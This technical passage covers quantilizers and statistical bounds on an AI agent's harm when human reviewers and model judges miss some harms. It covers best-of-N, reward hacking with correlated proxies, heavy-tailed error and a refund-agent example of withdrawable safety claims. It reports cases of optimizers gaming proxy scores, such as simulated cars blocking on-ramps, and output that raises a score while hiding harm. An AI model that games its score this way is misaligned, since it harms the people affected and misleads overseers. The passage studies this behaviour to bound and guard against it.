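Statisticians have recently built tests that combine a few reliable human labels with many unreliable automated ones. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed one to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit p₀. People label a small set of outputs, and a language model judges both that set and a much larger one. The small set gives estimates of the judge's s and a, which convert the limit on failures into a limit on flags:

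f₀ = a + (s − a)p₀.

The test then lowers f₀ by a margin to allow for uncertainty in s, a and the flag rate. The model passes only if the judge's flag rate is below this lowered threshold. At a 5% significance level, a model whose failure rate is at or above p₀ should pass at most about 5% of the time.

A test that controls this error can still be of little use for rare harms. Suppose p₀ is 0.1%, and the judge catches 60 of 100 harmful examples and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless ones. It then reviews 10,000 draws from γ. Without a margin, the limit on the flag rate would be about 1.06%. The margin, which comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, lowers the limit to about 0.52%. A harmless γ would have a flag rate of about 1%, so it would usually fail the test.

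The theory also assumes that the labeled examples are independent random draws from the same source as the larger set. At a prevalence of 0.1%, people would have to label about 100,000 random actions to find 100 harmful ones. A designer would probably plant harmful actions instead, and the certificate would then depend on how closely the planted actions resemble the harmful ones γ produces. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be less precise when failures are rare, and suggest exact limits for such cases. Their synthetic experiments used a limit of 25%.

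*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates p, s and a together, choosing the values that best fit the human and automated labels. It restricts s and a to a plausible range calculated from the human labels, so that a few unlucky labels can't produce an absurd estimate of the judge's quality. In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with leading alternatives.

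The method estimates prevalence rather than giving a pass or fail, and a lower average error doesn't make the estimate a safe upper limit. Shen and colleagues analyze a simplified version that fixes s and a at assumed values. If those values are wrong, collecting more data won't remove the resulting bias. When failures are rare, an error in the assumed false alarm rate distorts the estimate much more than an equal error in the detection rate.

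A second version groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates for each group. This cut the error by up to about 30%. It helps when the judge is less reliable on cases it finds difficult, but it is unlikely to isolate a blind spot, because the judge may be as confident about a harm it misses as about a harmless action. Human labels within a group could reveal the difference, but only if people recognize the harm.

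### Where the reference labels come from

Lee et al., Feng et al. and Shen et al. all treat the human labels as correct. Lee et al. do so because they want to estimate how people would have judged the outputs. A quantilizer's designer needs to know how harmful the actions actually are, and human labels may be wrong about that too. Feng et al. warn that any bias in the human labels carries over into the certificate.

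Suppose ordinary reviewers catch 60% of the harms that a panel of experts recognizes, but the experts recognize only half of all harms. If the reviewers catch nothing that the experts miss, their true detection rate is 30%. After 10,000 draws with no flags, the upper limit on prevalence should then be 0.1%, twice the 0.05% calculated from the 60% rate. The designer needs a better panel to discover that the experts miss half of all harms, and that panel's detection rate is also unknown.

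Planted harms don't require an expert panel, because the person who builds a harmful action knows what is wrong with it. But the measurement is then limited by what the builder can imagine instead of by what experts can recognize. Outcome records depend less on anyone's imagination, but they also have gaps.

Designers can estimate how much reviewers miss by searching old samples for newly discovered kinds of harm and counting how many cases the original reviewers flagged. If reviewers flagged 25 of the 40 harms now recognized in samples from five years ago, they detected about 63% of those harms. Their rate for all harms in those samples was probably lower, since some may still be undiscovered. Today's reviewers may do better or worse, but the estimate includes harms that nobody would have thought to plant five years ago.

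If a second panel finds ten harms that the first missed, a better third panel finds one more and a still better fourth finds none, that is good evidence that few simple oversights remain. But every panel can still miss a harm that nobody knows about yet. In 1960, for example, no panel would have objected to the release of chlorofluorocarbons, because nobody knew that they damage the ozone layer.

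## Turning the judged cost into a bound on the quantilizer

The simplest way to bound a quantilizer's harm is to find a k that covers all of γ's expected cost, including the harms that reviewers miss, and multiply it by 1/q. This bound is looser than necessary, because reviewing the quantilizer's own proposals avoids the factor of 1/q for the harms that reviewers notice.

Every action's true cost is at most its judged cost plus its missed cost, so

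E_Q[c] ≤ E_Q[ĉ] + E_Q[m].

The missed cost is never negative, so the quantilizer theorem applies to it too. This gives E_Q[m] ≤ E_γ[m]/q, and so

E_Q[c] ≤ E_Q[ĉ] + E_γ[m]/q.

Suppose γ has an average judged cost of 0.1 and an average missed cost of 0.01. With q = 0.01, dividing the total cost by q gives a bound of 0.11/0.01 = 11. If reviewers also judge the quantilizer's proposals and find an average cost of 0.5, only the missed cost has to be divided by q, and the bound falls to 0.5 + 0.01/0.01 = 1.5.

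Reviewing more proposals makes the 0.5 more precise but not the 0.01. The 0.01 has to come from an outside source, such as planted harms or accident records. The inequality also assumes that reviewers would judge an action the same way in both samples.

### Removing what reviewers flag

Designers can also use the reviewers' judgments to remove harmful actions. Suppose γ assigns equal probability to 10,000 actions, 20 of which are harmful and cost 100 each. The expected cost of γ is 0.2. If reviewers check every action and remove 16 of the harmful ones, the expected cost falls to 4 × 100/9,984, or about 0.04, and all of it is missed cost.

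A quantilizer with q = 0.01 now draws from the top 100 or so. If the four missed harms are unrelated to U, its expected cost is still about 0.04. If all four rank in the top 100, its expected cost is about 4 × 100/100 = 4. Without the filter, these costs would have been 0.2 and 20.

People can't check every action a real agent might take, so the filter is usually an automated grader that checks each candidate, or a person who checks each proposal before the agent acts. The bound depends on when the filter runs. Suppose it flags 0.9% of γ's actions, all in the top 1% by U. If the filter runs before the ranking, the quantilizer makes no remaining action more than about 101 times as likely as it was under γ. If the filter runs afterwards, and the agent draws again whenever its proposal is flagged, only a tenth of the top 1% remains, so each of those actions, including any harmful ones the filter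 missed, is 1,000 times as likely as under γ.

The agent could instead do nothing when the filter flags its proposal. This keeps the limit at 100 and is a good option wherever doing nothing is safe.

### When missed harms score well

The gap between 0.04 and 4 depends on how much of the missed harm ranks highly. If a share h of γ's missed cost belongs to actions in the top fraction q, then

E_Q[m] = (h/q) × E_γ[m].

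When harm and U are unrelated, h is about equal to q and selection makes no difference on average. In the example, each missed harm in the top 100 adds 1 to the expected cost. By chance alone, the four missed harms have a 96% chance of all falling outside the top 100 and about a one in 100 million chance of all falling inside it. A result near 4 would therefore mean that the harm is connected with a high score.

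Leaving a harm out of U does not by itself create such a connection. Suppose a delivery drone's score rewards speed and ignores noise. If noisy routes are no faster than quiet ones, the best-scoring routes will be about as noisy as the rest. But if the fastest routes pass low over people's houses, the noisiest routes will score highest.

Laidlaw and colleagues show this in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The designers want to reduce total commute time but score the cars on average speed, which is a sensible substitute under ordinary driving. Cars trained on that score blocked the highway's on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely, so a reviewer who watched only the highway would have approved. But drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the true score fell from about −2,300 under the reference policy to about −57,000.

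U and the reviewers are likely to share omissions like this, because the same people often write both U and the reviewers' instructions. Marklund and colleagues model a score as built from a message of limited length, so it can reflect only the preferences that the message conveys. Instructions based on the same message would have the same gaps, although human reviewers also bring their own sense of what is harmful. The connection is more direct if developers trained U on the reviewers' ratings, because persuasive output can then both raise U and hide the harm.

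When U and the reviewers leave out the same harm, a designer should plan for the figure near 4. Protecting the things people care about usually takes time, money or effort, and an agent that neglects them can use those resources to raise its score. The lower figure is plausible for harms that bring the agent no advantage. Some harms also lower U, such as a crash that delays a delivery, and a quantilizer will tend to avoid those.

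The 16 harms that reviewers caught provide some evidence of whether harm is related to U. If the two were unrelated, only 0.16 of these harms would rank in the top 100 on average. If eight of them do, the connection is strong. If the four missed harms follow the same pattern, two of them will be in the top 100 and the expected cost will be about 2. Finding none of the 16 in the top 100 is less reassuring about the missed harms, because reviewers tend to catch the harms that designers thought of, and designers may have penalized those same harms in U.

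### Quantilizing as cautious optimization

Taylor gave a second interpretation of quantilizers, in which the agent has an estimate g of each action's true value f. The estimate may be badly wrong about some actions, but its average error under γ is at most k. Taylor asked what the agent should do if an opponent chooses the true values, within that limit, to make the agent do as badly as possible.

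The opponent gains nothing by making an action better than its estimate. The error therefore acts as a non-negative cost, c = g − f, with an average of at most k under γ. To do the most damage, the opponent puts all of this error on the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor. If that factor is t, the agent loses kt on average. Under that limit, as before, the quantilizer with q = 1/t does best by the agent's own estimate, so the agent should choose q to maximize

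E_Q[g] − k/q,

and do nothing if even the best result is below zero, the value of doing nothing.

Suppose that g follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 under γ, so that the top fraction q has an average of 1 + ln(1/q). With k = 0.04, as in the filtered example, and cost measured in the same units as value, the guarantees are:

| q | Average estimate | Largest possible loss | Guaranteed value |
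|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4.22 | 1 | 3.22 |
| 0.01 | 5.61 | 4 | 1.61 |
| 0.001 | 7.91 | 40 | −32.09 |

For this distribution, the best q equals k. A designer who skipped the filter and had k = 0.2 would do best with q = 0.2, which guarantees about 1.6.

Under this reading, designers can also include judged costs in the ranking. If U measures an action's benefits correctly, an agent can rank actions by U − ĉ, which overestimates the true value by at most m. Optimizing the judgments may well move more of the missed harm into the top-ranked actions, raising h. But E_γ[m]/q already covers the case where all the missed harm is in those actions, so the bound holds as long as the designer's limit on E_γ[m] is correct.

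### Squared error and best-of-N

Later researchers proved guarantees for methods that developers use more often than quantilizing. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied best-of-N selection, where a reward model scores the responses. They assume that the reward model's squared error averages ε² over responses from the reference policy, and they bound how far best-of-N's true reward can fall below that of a better comparison policy.

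Their bound has two parts. The first shrinks as N grows, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain a good response. The second is proportional to √(N·ε²), so it grows with N. This second part comes from the same multiplication as the quantilizer theorem. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, so the average squared error is at most N·ε², and the average error is at most the square root of that.

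The same step gives a second bound on a quantilizer's missed cost:

E_Q[m] ≤ √(E_γ[m²]/q).

In the filtered example, the average of m² is about 4 × 100²/10,000 = 4. With q = 0.01, this bound is therefore √400 = 20, five times the ordinary theorem's bound of 4. If every action instead had a missed cost of 0.04, the squared version would give 0.4 and the ordinary one would still give 4. Squared error is therefore the better measure when reviewers make many small mistakes, but a poor one for rare, severe harms.

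Huang and colleagues also prove that the growth with N can occur. In their experiments with school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as N increased. They propose a more cautious method that draws each response with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. Its guarantee doesn't weaken as N increases. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) seeks a compromise between this method and best-of-N.

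A quantilizer with a fixed q can also use more computation, by drawing more candidates, without becoming more selective. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, arrived at the same design while pursuing a different goal. They measure success by win rate, how often the chosen response is better than an ordinary draw from the reference policy. By this measure, best-of-N is nearly optimal when N is well tuned, but it still exploits the reward model's errors when N is too large. To prevent that, they sample from the top 1/M of the reference policy's responses, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

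The error term in their guarantee is proportional to M·ε, where ε is how often the reward model picks the wrong one of two ordinary responses. This term has the same form as k/q. But a win rate counts a disastrous response and a slightly disappointing one as equal losses, so the expected cost can be large even when the win rate is high.

### Correlation with the true score

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the stated score and the true score have a correlation of r under the reference policy. They then bound how much a new policy improves the true score. Measuring both scores in standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

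gain in true score ≥ (1/r) × [gain in stated score − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. For a quantilizer that makes a single decision, it is at most 1/q − 1.

With q = 0.01, χ² is 99. If stated scores follow a bell curve, the top 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of r = 0.9, the amount subtracted is about 4.3, so the formula can't rule out a loss. It guarantees a gain only if r is above about 0.96. With q = 0.1, r only needs to be above about 0.81.

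A designer could estimate r by comparing U with reviewers' judgments, but missed harms can make the estimate much too high. Suppose an action's true value is U minus its harm, U has a variance of 1, and four actions in 10,000 each do 100 units of harm, unrelated to U. The harm adds about 4 to the variance of the true value, so r is actually 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the reviewers miss all of these harms, the designer would estimate r as 1. The formula would then subtract nothing, and the designer would count every gain in U as a real gain.

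Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true score that has the assumed correlation. Their bound is somewhat tighter than the earlier formula, limiting the loss to 1.78 standard deviations instead of 1.86 for the quantilizer with q = 0.01 and r = 0.9. The correlation needed to guarantee a gain stays the same. They also point out that the assumption doesn't limit how bad the true score can be where the reference policy never goes. A quantilizer making a single decision can't go there, since it takes only actions that γ might take.

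### Heavy-tailed error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how limiting only the KL divergence from a reference policy can fail. The paper treats the stated reward as the true value plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as the size increases. The paper proves that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, a policy can have an arbitrarily high stated reward and almost no divergence from the reference policy, with a true value no better than the reference policy's.

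Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² under the reference policy, so errors above a million have a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average error, yet its divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00015 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make these errors at most 100 times as likely, which would add at most about 0.0002 to the average error.

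The cap prevents this failure, but it doesn't ensure that selection helps. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among outcomes whose stated reward exceeds a threshold. This is a quantilizer whose q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the true value and the error are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the average true value eventually falls back to the reference policy's average. The highest scores then come almost entirely from error. With very light-tailed, independent errors and no upper limit on true value, the average true value instead rises without limit.

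Tests of two open-source reward models found no clear sign of heavy tails. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model had a roughly bell-shaped distribution. A policy that 1% of the time used the best text from a search for extreme scores would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.03.

This is weaker evidence about missed harm. Kwa and colleagues note that the stated reward can look light-tailed even if the true value and the error are both heavy-tailed, though they consider this unusual. It happens when U omits a severe harm. If an action has a hidden cost of 10,000, its true value is 10,000 lower and its error is 10,000 higher, so the two changes cancel out in U. The harm then does not affect the distribution of scores, and the error and true value are not independent.

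Researchers have since looked for better limits than KL divergence. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL divergence and can penalize large increases in probability more heavily. They prove bounds on how far the reward can inflate under a class of heavy-tailed errors. The strictest divergence in the family is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any probability has risen, so limiting it to ln(1/q) imposes the quantilizer's cap of 1/q on that factor. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-penalized learning with light-tailed noise but leaves heavy-tailed errors to future work.

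### Choosing q

Let τ now stand for the largest expected cost per decision that the designer will tolerate (earlier, it stood for people's distribution over actions). The bound k/q is at most τ when

q ≥ k/τ.

In the earlier example, reviewers flagged none of 10,000 draws from γ and caught 60 of 100 planted harms, which put an upper bound of about 0.06% on the prevalence of harm. If every harmful action has a cost of 1, then k = 0.06%. A designer who will accept harm in 1% of decisions can set q no lower than 0.06. This is the strictest selection the evidence supports, though a larger q may give a better guarantee.

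Bounding visible and missed harm separately can justify a lower q. The 60 planted harms that reviewers caught imply a detection rate of at least 51%, so missed harms make up at most 0.03% × 0.49/0.51, or about 0.029%, of γ. Suppose reviewers then judge 1,000 of the quantilizer's proposals and flag none, which limits visible harm to about 0.3%. That leaves 0.7% for missed harm, so q can be as low as 0.029/0.7, or about 0.04. The result depends on three limits, each with up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the designer can be only 85% confident in it.

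The benefit is much greater when reviewers miss little. With a detection rate of at least 95%, the simple rule requires q ≥ 0.032, while the split version allows about 0.0023. But the designer must choose q before the review, and at q = 0.0023, producing 1,000 proposals takes more than 400,000 draws from γ.

The tolerated cost, τ, has to reflect how often the agent acts. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a year and causes harm in 1% of them will cause harm 100 times a year. If the designer will accept only five harmful actions a year, τ is 0.05%. The rule then requires q ≥ 1.2, which is impossible because q can't exceed 1.

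If k exceeds τ, the evidence has not shown that even plain imitation of γ is acceptable. The true cost of γ may still be far below k, and more review could show this. With a detection rate of 51%, about 12,000 draws with no flags would lower k to 0.05% and justify imitation. Justifying q = 0.1 would take about 120,000 such draws.

### A claim that can be withdrawn

A number such as "at most 1%" means little without the assumptions behind it, so the designer should state them together. Suppose the agent in the 0.06% example handles refund requests for a shop and can pay out at most $500 per request. The designer could claim, with at least 90% confidence, that at q = 0.06 the agent mishandles at most 1% of requests and so loses at most $5 per request on average. The claim would come with conditions:

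| Condition | Finding that would withdraw the claim |
|---|---|
| The harms covered are paying the wrong person and paying the wrong amount | None, but a leak of customer data would need its own bound |
| Reviewers catch at least 51% of each kind | A kind of wrong payment that reviewers catch less often |
| No request can cost more than $500 | A way to trigger several payments from one request |
| The unit of review is one whole request, and costs add up across requests | A loss that develops only over several requests |
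| The 10,000 reviewed actions are independent draws from the current γ on realistic requests | A new version of the model, or a change in what customers ask for |

Revising U does not affect this claim, though it would affect a claim that relied on reviewing proposals. The evidence does not support lowering q below 0.06.

One missed harm is not necessarily a reason to withdraw the claim. A prevalence of 0.06% allows for about six wrong payments among the 10,000 reviewed requests, so a complaint that reveals one of them is consistent with that figure. If reviewers missed it through ordinary oversight, the measured detection rate already accounts for it. But if the reviewers' records never show which account received the money, they may be missing nearly every payment to the wrong person, and the 51% no longer holds for that kind of harm.

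Results after release can also contradict the claim. If the agent mishandled exactly 1% of requests, it would make about ten mistakes in 1,000 requests, and the chance of 20 or more would be below 1%. A designer who finds 20 mistakes should conclude that at least one condition is probably false.

If the new evidence doubles k to 0.12%, the designer can restore the 1% limit by raising q to 0.12. If reviewers turn out to miss a kind of harm, their sample sets no useful limit on k, and no choice of q will restore the 1% limit until the designer finds another way to bound that harm.
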